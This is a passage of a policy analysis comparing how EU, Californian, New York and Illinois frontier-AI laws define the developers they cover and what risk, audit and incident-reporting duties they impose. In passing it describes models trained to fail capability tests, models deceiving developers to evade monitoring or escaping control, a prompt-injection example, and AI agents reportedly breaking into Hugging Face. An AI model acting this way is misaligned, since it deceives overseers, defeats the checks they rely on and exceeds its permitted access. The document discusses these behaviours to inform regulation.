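The one-third rule has the same weakness. If post-training takes 20 per cent of the total compute, it takes a quarter as much as pre-training. Another company could therefore have added R1's reasoning training to DeepSeek's base model without reaching the one-third threshold.

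In September 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI found that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was newer and more capable. A regulator that used training compute to judge capability would have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. The finding does not show that GPT-5 fell below any legal threshold.

Extra inference compute can also make up for a smaller training run. Ansari argues that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in one that uses much more inference. He gives this as a possibility rather than a measured result. If he is right, such a model would fall well below both thresholds. None of the threshold rules he examined covers inference.

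Distillation creates another gap. A developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", so the student benefits from computation that took place in another run. Training a student with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text written by a teacher with 405 billion takes 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher also processes every token to give the student a probability for each possible next word, this takes another 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the accounting rules proposed by Erben and colleagues, the developer would count this additional processing but not the computation used to write the reusable text. Two students that might be almost equally capable would therefore fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold, one at 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the other at 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP.

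Combining existing models raises a similar problem. If a developer joins ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, because the combination may not be ten times as capable. They concede that developers could use this rule to hide computation, but they have seen no evidence of this.

Better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the amount halved every year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at first would take less than 10^25 after three years and four months. The real rate is uncertain, since experiments at frontier scale are extremely expensive. Erben and colleagues think training runs are still growing faster than efficiency is improving. Developers have usually used efficiency gains to train larger models, so the newest models still use a great deal of compute. A threshold may therefore still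 identify the companies at the frontier after it has stopped identifying every model with a particular dangerous skill.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) goes further in its criticism and rejects compute as a measure of whether AI is a weapon. Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of parameters on small, cheap chips. Researchers have built a dataset for training models to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied warships. Neither use requires a frontier model. Gupta and Reddie warn that a compute threshold will miss harmful systems like these and include large models that nobody could use as weapons.

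They are right that a government should not treat a compute threshold as a definition of dangerous AI. But they mainly criticise American export policy, and their examples are specialised military systems. The EU's rules cover general-purpose models, for which the scaling laws provide better evidence, and leave other dangers to other laws. Heim and Koessler themselves say that most AI rules, including those on discrimination, privacy and copyright, should not depend on training compute.

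### How many models a threshold covers

Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would have passed 10^25 FLOP by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. With uncertainty included, their estimates across the three dates ranged from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide to help much in deciding how many evaluators to hire, but even a number in the middle would heavily burden a regulator that has to examine each model closely.

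They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The higher threshold would exclude Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4, which they would probably consider previous-generation models that no longer need the closest attention.

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would help only temporarily. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, runs become ten times larger in about a year and a half. If all developers' runs grew equally fast, the number of models above 10^26 would soon reach the number that led the regulator to abandon the 10^25 threshold.

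### A first filter, a moving threshold or a capability test

Heim and Koessler address these problems by proposing that compute serve only as a first filter. A developer whose run passed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needed. Other laws use simple measures in this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks.

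They also argue that a crude measure should trigger only light or reversible duties. By this standard, regulators can reasonably require notification and tests on the basis of FLOP alone, and perhaps temporary security measures that the developer can drop if tests show they are unnecessary. A permanent ban on releasing a model simply because its training run was large would be much harder to justify.

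A filter works well for large but harmless models, since tests can clear them. But it misses dangerous models below the threshold, because their developers never have to submit them for testing. The EU's power of designation is meant to cover these models, but the Commission needs a way to find them. It could monitor published test results, but these would not reveal a model that a developer kept to itself.

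Another response is to revise the threshold regularly, but it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because smaller runs can then produce the same capabilities. The limited number of evaluators and society's growing ability to defend itself against older models are reasons to raise it. A lower threshold would also cover many old models that pose little risk.

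Erben and colleagues consider setting the threshold automatically at a tenth of the largest known run. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This would keep the focus on the frontier, but developers could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose, and smaller companies would find it hard to plan. Erben and colleagues prefer continuous assessment by an expert body, with formal reviews twice a year. Bommasani and colleagues think lawmakers should also make it possible to replace training compute as the measure, as well as to change the threshold.

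Capability tests could eventually replace compute thresholds, or catch models that those thresholds miss. They measure what regulators care about, but they cannot trigger a duty that has to begin before training. Their results also depend on how evaluators phrase the questions and which tools they give the model. A model may have an ability and still fail the test, because the evaluators did not find the right way to bring it out or because the developer trained the model to fail.

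The tests also have to account for inference. A model that cannot break into a computer system on its first attempt might succeed on its thousandth, so evaluators must decide how many attempts to allow. If training compute is the only trigger, a developer that later gives the model more time, more attempts or better tools will not have to test it again.

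## The case for duties on the developer as a company

A developer can make a model more dangerous without retraining it, such as by giving it better tools or running hundreds of copies together. It can also cause harm through carelessness that has little to do with any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2025, therefore want the law to bind large frontier AI companies and cover all their risky work at the frontier. They argue that much of the serious risk depends on how a company behaves, that its spending shows whether it is at the frontier, and that rules for companies will outlast rules for models.

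### Risks beyond any one model

Even a well-written law on the properties of models would not address some failures by developers. A developer might guard a new training algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal controls meant to prevent such sabotage.

Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that has no secret biological knowledge, and a much weaker model trained on dangerous unpublished data about biological threats. Someone who tested them separately might find little to worry about, but the agent could use the weaker model's knowledge. Similarly, hundreds of small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large model, even if each used too little compute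 to exceed a legal threshold.

Internal deployment adds risks. If a developer uses a model to trade on financial markets, the danger depends partly on the model and partly on the trading strategy, the staff and the other software. If the developer lets a misaligned model train new models or monitor its cybersecurity, the fault can spread to other parts of the company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about outside audits. It argues that auditors should examine a company's software, hardware and governance together, because even a model that the company never releases can cause harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many co-authors, so it is not independent support for their view.

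Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. American regulators approve drugs one by one, and a drug rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. AI services resemble bank products because developers keep changing them and attackers keep finding new weaknesses. For example, an attacker might hide instructions on a web page that trick an AI agent into revealing a user's private information.

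The comparison with drug companies works best for models that stay on the developer's servers, because a developer cannot recall published weights the way a drug company can recall pills.

These examples are a good reason to give companies duties that cover security, staff and internal deployment, but not yet a reason to use spending as the trigger. California's SB 53 already imposes several such duties, with a training run as the first trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid would bring many of the benefits they want and call it a sensible intermediate step.

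### A billion dollars a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would count spending on models that learn from large, varied datasets and are meant to match or surpass typical human ability across a wide range of intellectual tasks. They offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration. A legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

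An estimated five to ten American firms work at the frontier. A high spending threshold would let a regulator with few technical experts concentrate on these firms and leave start-ups alone. The sample law counts planned spending, so it would also cover a new laboratory with a $2 billion budget in its first year, before it had trained or sold anything.

A threshold of $1 billion would still miss some companies that train very large models. At the chip rental price used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $125 million. A company could complete seven such runs in a year for $875 million and stay below the threshold if it kept its other costs low. Legislators who wanted to cover every company that trains at this scale would need a much lower threshold.

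Spending is also hard to define. A company that buys $3 billion of chips could count all of it in the year of purchase, or $600 million a year over five years. Only the first method would take it past the threshold. If customers use the same chips at night, the company must also decide how much of the chips' cost to count as research. Regulators could settle these questions with accounting rules, but Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds for requiring this sort of definition.

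### When training methods change

In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's compute threshold. They base this on model sizes given in a Microsoft paper, and they warn that those sizes could be wrong.

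OpenAI's spending would have brought it under a company-based law whichever method it used. Changes in method are a greater problem for a regulator that relies on compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that developers used to improve their models mainly by making pre-training larger, so governments could identify the companies doing this from their purchases of chips and energy.

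New methods also make training compute harder to define. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, it is unclear whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after its release, some of the compute used to run it may count as training. Developers might also use a large model to design a successor that needs far less compute, and legislators would have to decide whether the rules should still cover the successor. States could answer these questions differently and so disagree about whether the same model is covered.

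A law that requires a report on every new model has to define "new", which is difficult because developers constantly adjust and combine existing models. SB 53 leaves part of this decision to large developers, whose safety frameworks must explain when they consider a model changed enough to need a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a company instead report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it is training, storing or running. Between those reports, it would disclose any decision likely to make its systems much more capable or more dangerous.

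This approach works well when developers change what they spend money on, but it would not work if they needed far less money. If a new method let a company build a frontier model for $20 million, a spending trigger would miss that company, just as a compute trigger would miss a model that needed little training.

### How three states define the companies they bind

The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) combines a test of the model with a test of the company. A company is a frontier developer if it has a training run above 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer if its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. That revenue includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controlling owner.

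The revenue can come from any business, so a car maker that sells $50 billion of cars and trains one model above 10^26 operations is a large frontier developer, while a start-up that trains an identical model may not be. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A laboratory that makes its first sales in 2027 and earns $2 billion that year therefore does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, even if it uses a very powerful model internally throughout 2027.

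New York first chose a test much closer to the one that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version then enacted defined a "large developer" as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute to train such models. Lawmakers later replaced this definition to match California's. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the law's softening to a clash between the technology industry and sponsors who wanted stronger rules.

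The amended New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and repeats most of its definitions word for word. It differs in a few ways:

- A "person" can be a group of people or companies "acting in concert".
- The law applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.
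- Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research on AI.
- A large frontier developer must file a statement identifying itself and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it.

The last provision gives the regulator a list of the companies it supervises. The word "operates" also appears to cover a company that runs an unreleased model only for its own staff in Manhattan. New York's new definitions take effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says this delay gives developers more time to prepare.

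Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two figures and also treats a group acting in concert as one person. Its definition of a frontier developer is slightly shorter than those of California and New York, which refer to the compute a person "has used, or intends to use". That wording makes it fairly clear that a company that only adjusts somebody else's model is outside the definition. Illinois refers to a person who trains a frontier model with enough compute. An earlier Illinois General Assembly draft also addressed people who modify frontier models, but the enacted definition omits that wording.

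California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider how easily companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Outsiders can check a company's revenue if it publishes its accounts, but training compute is harder to verify because often only the developer knows it. The legislature would have to make any changes the department recommends.

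### Four invented developers

Four imaginary companies show how much the choice of trigger matters. The first is a large laboratory with annual revenue of $20 billion. It spends $15 billion on research and has trained a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which it sells worldwide. The second is a well-funded laboratory with no revenue but $5 billion from investors. It is spending $2 billion this year and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which only its own researchers use.

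The small firm earns $20 million a year. It has distilled a leading model into a smaller one, which took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and is almost as good at finding software flaws. It sells the smaller model in Europe and the United States. The bank has revenue of $30 billion and an AI budget of $1.5 billion. It downloads a published model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and fine-tunes it with another 10^23 FLOP to advise customers and assess loans.

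| Company | EU rules on systemic risk (10^25 FLOP) | SB 53 (10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue) | Research spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Yes | Yes, as a large frontier developer | Yes |
| Well-funded laboratory without revenue | Not until it places the model on the EU market | Yes, but with only the lighter duties | Yes |
| Small firm with a distilled model | Only if the Commission designates the model | No | No |
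| Bank that fine-tunes a model | No | No | No, under the sample definition |

The large laboratory is little help in choosing between the three triggers, because all of them cover it. The well-funded laboratory is the best example in favour of a spending trigger. SB 53 does not require it to publish a safety framework or to send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The laboratory uses its model only internally, so the law leaves out the duties that would matter most. The spending trigger would cover the laboratory fully. So would New York's original test, because at $125 million per 10^26 FLOP the laboratory's run cost about $250 million, well above the $100 million limit.

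The small firm avoids the duties unless the European Commission notices it. New York's original law came a little closer to covering it. According to Mondaq, that law had a provision for some models with "similar or equivalent capabilities" whose compute cost more than $5 million. The small firm's model would have cost about $5.3 million at the same prices, so it might have counted as a frontier model. But the firm would still not have been a large developer, because it had not spent $100 million.

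None of the triggers covers the bank, even though it is richer than the large laboratory. Its fine-tuning falls far below the EU's one-third limit for modified models, and SB 53 excludes it because it did not carry out the original training run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that under New York's law, too, companies that only use others' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers. A trigger that simply counted "AI spending" would cover the bank, so the sample law's narrower definition of research is essential.

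Leaving out the bank seems reasonable if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, since the bank contributed little to the model's abilities. A law on the uses of AI would be a more natural fit for unfair loan decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such laws can reach very widely. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect a person's access to a job or to services such as banking. They argue that even a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

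### Dangerous models from small firms

The small firm in the table illustrates an objection to placing duties only on the largest companies. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that duties on the largest companies might then not be enough. They argue that these duties would still be necessary, because the most advanced models would bring risks of their own, such as agents that deceive their developers during training.

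They suggest a separate set of rules for models behind the frontier if the dangerous work remains within a manageable number of firms. They also recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly using frontier models. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt that such limits would work without close international cooperation. They admit they have no very good answer. California's legislature recognised the same gap in its findings for SB 53, where it said that smaller companies' models may one day need additional legislation.

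Duties on large companies can still give some protection against small ones that use distillation. The larger model would have had to write trillions of words to train the imaginary firm's model. A developer that sells access through its own servers can see when a customer is buying text on this scale, and a law could require it to find out why. This would not work if the developer had published the weights, because the small firm could then produce the text on rented chips. A power like the European Commission's to designate individual models below the threshold would therefore remain useful.

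### Splitting up the company

A developer could try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, so that none spends more than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this tactic. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners responsible for its conduct or combine several companies in a bankruptcy case. American labour law has a test for whether separate firms are really one employer, and banking regulators check whether firms have the same controlling owner. An attempt to split up a frontier developer would probably be obvious, because so few companies work at the frontier.

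The state laws deal with this by adding up the revenue of affiliates, but California's definition of a frontier developer does not add up their compute. Suppose one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and a sister company then uses another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but each company could argue that it used less than 10^26. A Californian court might reject this argument, and it would be harder to make in New York and Illinois, where the law treats a group acting in concert as one person.

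A well-funded developer can fall outside the revenue test without deceiving anyone. A technology giant that owns a minority stake in a laboratory, without controlling it, is not an affiliate. The well-funded laboratory in the table could therefore receive all its money from some of the world's richest companies and still have no revenue under SB 53.

### Protection for incumbents

A rule that covers only the largest AI companies is a poor way to shield them from competition, because they pay for the audits and paperwork while a start-up with $20 million in revenue pays nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this point in favour of high spending triggers, which they expect to reduce the pressure towards a concentrated market. It also responds to critics close to the White House, who argue that leading AI companies are lobbying for rules that would protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors'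 costs, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

A fast-growing challenger may have a stronger objection. If its revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million, the following year it takes on all the duties of a large frontier developer, the same duties that apply to competitors forty times its size. A legislature could reduce this jump by phasing in the duties.

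Incumbents could also gain by helping to write the rules. The US government has been considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would have the force of law. An article in Lawfare proposes that the body should bind all frontier developers and that a government agency should supervise it. Its decisions could be appealed to the agency and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that the industry would capture the body. The article argues that every regulator faces this danger and that careful design can limit it.

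The industry pressed for softer rules in New York. It would have had little reason to do so if, as critics suggest, it had wanted strict rules to keep out rivals.

### Duties without a standard

Ball and Ramakrishnan say much more about which companies a law should cover than about what those companies should do. The possible requirements they describe range from publishing information about risky activities to the licences and constant inspections that nuclear power plants face. In between, a developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to its board. The two authors take no position on which is best, partly because they may disagree with each other.

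Critics can object that a duty to "manage risk" is too vague to enforce. The American laws make the duty more precise by requiring companies to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them, but this lets each company set its own standard. ARI, an advocacy group, complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It says each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. SB 53 would not necessarily prevent this, because a large developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

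Duties on developers are vague partly because nobody yet understands AI well. Experts still disagree about how to measure a model's tendency to deceive people, so a detailed rule could soon be wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law's main task for now is to help the government and the public learn about the risks. Even so, lawmakers could require adequate protection for a model's weights without settling those disagreements.

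Independent auditors could make general duties more specific by comparing a company's conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, from those that rely heavily on the company's own information to those that could rule out serious deception. They say the two highest are not yet feasible. A regulator could therefore now require a useful audit of a whole company, but not one that would reliably catch a company determined to lie.

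### What the developers want

OpenAI used to resist binding rules. On 9 September 2026, after some of its agents had broken into the AI repository Hugging Face, it asked Congress for what its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" (The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). It wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory incident reports. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that developers would have to evaluate models before deploying them.

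OpenAI had opposed separate state laws but promised to support them until Congress acted. It also endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had earlier declined to support. NDTV describes this as a move closer to the position of Anthropic, which already favoured tighter regulation. Both companies also supported Illinois' SB 315, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

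Unlike Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, OpenAI's would base the rules on what models can do, not on the size of the company. Yet the rules would cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) reports that start-ups, small developers and researchers would not bear the same burdens.

These aims conflict for the small firm with the distilled model. If duties depend on capability, the firm should have them because its model is almost as good as a leading one at finding flaws in software. If the law exempts the firm because it is a start-up, the duties also depend on size. OpenAI did not name a bill that would resolve this, and it left the capability thresholds to Congress and regulators.

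A law based on capabilities also has to ensure that somebody looks for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look. Compulsory tests would remove much of this incentive, but Congress would first need another trigger, such as compute or spending, to determine which developers the tests apply to.

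## Risk management and incident reporting duties in existing laws

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already have laws that require developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks and report serious incidents. The table compares the three state laws with the duties Australia proposed in November 2026. Its sources are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the Illinois General Assembly's act and Piper Alderman's account of the Australian plan.

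| Law | Safety framework | Outside evaluation or audit | Reportable incident | Deadline | Authority notified | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Large developers write, publish and follow their own | Not compulsory, but the framework must explain the use of outside assessors | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
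| New York: RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: SB 315 | As in California, from 2028 | Independent audit every year, from 2028 | As in California | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at risk | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
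| Australia (proposal) | Companies publish one and keep it up to date | Independent evaluation | Not defined | "Rapidly" | Australian government | "Significant penalties", with no figure | Not set |

New York's RAISE Act applies its 72-hour incident reporting rule to every frontier developer, although The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes it as a rule for companies with revenue above $500 million. California and Illinois also apply their own reporting deadlines to every frontier developer.

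Illinois brings in its duties in two stages. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and from that day large developers must register and frontier developers must report incidents. The act delays both the audit and the safety framework until 2028, though MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* gives that date only for the audit. The delay matters little to a company that already publishes the same framework for California.

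### The EU's law and its voluntary code

According to European Commission guidance, the EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to evaluate those models, including through organised attempts to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce their risks. Developers must also document serious incidents and report them to the authorities, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. These duties apply even to models published under an open licence. They began on 2 August 2025, but developers have extra time to comply for models already on the market by then, so the regulator must know when each model was launched to tell which duties apply.

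In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, to help developers comply. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have done so. Developers that have not signed must still meet the Act's requirements and find another way to show that they do.

A developer that follows the code's safety chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework, which must explain who in the company is responsible for risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's technology department, lists four responsibilities the company must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The people who hold them need enough staff, money, information and computing resources, and the company must promote a healthy "risk culture". SB 53 addresses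 the subject in a single line, which requires large developers to describe their "internal governance practices".

The code is more specific here than the American laws, but DG CNECT considers the assignment of responsibilities the part of this commitment that most needs clarifying. Its checklist for companies came out on 28 October 2026, almost three months after the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act.

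### Who judges the safety framework

The American laws require a framework to cover ten subjects, from thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the security of unreleased weights, but do not specify what a developer must promise on any of them. A developer could commit to testing every three months or once a year whether its models can help with biological weapons, and either commitment would satisfy the wording.

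A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so if it drops a safeguard on 1 June, the public might not find out until 1 July.

California and New York require frameworks covering the same ten subjects, but California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each one, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Morrison Foerster describes the required frameworks as identical, but New York's regulator could use the state's wording to object to a vague framework.

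A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to explain the redactions where it can and keep the full text for five years. Neither California nor New York gives outsiders a routine right to read the unredacted text.

Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Advocates had wanted the same requirement in the California and New York laws. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must keep the unredacted report for the life of the model plus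 five years (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The auditor must establish whether the developer "substantially complied" with the part of the act on frameworks and transparency. It also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. It does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough. In the biological weapons example, the auditor would check that the yearly test took place, but would not have to judge whether yearly testing is frequent enough. The duty to report incidents is in a different part of the act, so the audit covers it only through what the framework says about responding to incidents.

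Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms of engagement so that a developer cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. The Illinois act includes neither. They also warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models. An annual audit, which is all Illinois requires, would need extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and some automatic monitoring in between.

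The Australian Computer Society's question about who has the skills to carry out evaluations also applies in Illinois. MultiState notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise the law depends on.

The EU comes closest to judging a developer's work by an outside standard. If a company's answers are insufficient, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92 of the AI Act, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission says it can also demand measures to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission is building secure test environments so it does not have to rely on what developers tell it.

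New York has started to build something similar without a clear legal power. In November the governor launched a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review safety frameworks. The RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre access to unreleased models, so the depth of its evaluations may depend on developers' willingness to cooperate.

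### What counts as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It means any of these events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
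- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

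Most near misses therefore fall outside the definition. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft. A cyberattack in which an AI agent did $900 million of damage without injuring anyone would arguably not count either.

Deception is the exception, because it is reportable even if it does no harm. The developer still has to judge whether the behaviour shows a "materially increased" risk, and it has an interest in deciding that it does not. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" is exempt, but this exemption is fairly narrow. If a model deceived its developer during an ordinary test of its programming skills, the developer might have to report it, because the test wasn't designed to elicit deception.

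New York originally chose a much wider definition. According to National Law Review, it covered the theft, accidental release or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and the unauthorised use of a frontier model. A theft counted even if it injured nobody. In 2026 the legislature replaced this with California's definition, which simplified compliance for companies that operate in both states but excluded most near misses.

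Employees may reveal some of what companies need not report. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which it defines more widely here than it does for reporting, so that stealing model weights counts if it leads to property damage. Companies may not punish these employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must normally pass the concerns on to directors every quarter.

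Illinois has almost the same whistleblower protections. New York's first version of the RAISE Act also prohibited retaliation, but the amended act has no section on whistleblowers, so an employee in New York would have to rely on other laws.

### When the clock starts

The reporting deadlines start when an incident is identified, rather than when it occurs. In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's 72 hours run either from that same point or from a "determination" that there was an incident.

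Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control on 1 March and injures someone. At noon on 12 March, engineers find logs that make the cause fairly clear, and the company's investigation confirms it on 20 March. In Illinois, the report is due by noon on 15 March. California's act does not define "discovery", so the report there is due on 27 March if finding the logs counts as discovery, but on 4 April if discovery means the end of the investigation.

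New York's deadline in this example should also be 15 March. The act joins its two starting points only with "or", so a company might argue that it can count from its own determination, which would move the deadline to 23 March. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the reasonable-belief test almost pointless. Illinois avoids the argument by providing only one starting point.

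A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident is fairer to the developer, which cannot report an incident it does not know about. But it also gives companies a reason to look less carefully. If nobody had read the logs, the deadline would not have started in any of the three states. The frameworks partly address this, because they must describe how the company identifies incidents. If a large developer promised to check its logs daily and then stopped, it would violate its own framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty.

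When an incident could soon kill or badly hurt someone, the developer has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The developer must still send the ordinary report to the AI regulator.

The ordinary report can be very short. The developer gives the date, explains why the event qualifies and describes it in a "short and plain statement". The states' reporting forms must also include a question about whether the incident involved the internal use of a model. The acts don't require the developer to explain what caused the incident or what it has done to prevent another. New York's regulator can ask for such follow-up information by making new rules, without new legislation, but SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power.

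### Models that stay inside the company

The American definitions of an incident cover models whether or not the developer has released them. If an unreleased model used by the company's own researchers deceives them to escape monitoring, the developer may have to report the deception.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. California lets a company choose another reasonable schedule by informing the authority in writing, while New York and Illinois require the regulator's agreement. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines.

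The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that has made no assessments has nothing to summarise. But it would have trouble explaining why it had made none, because its framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use.

The public learns much less about these models. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. If a company used a model internally for a year before releasing it, the state could receive four confidential summaries before the public received any report on it. The EU's rules have a larger gap, because they cover internal use only in some cases.

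### Data centres and cloud companies

The three state laws place no duties on data centre operators or cloud companies as such. Each law requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering, including by outsiders. If a developer keeps its weights on rented machines, these laws do not let the regulator order the company renting them out to do anything.

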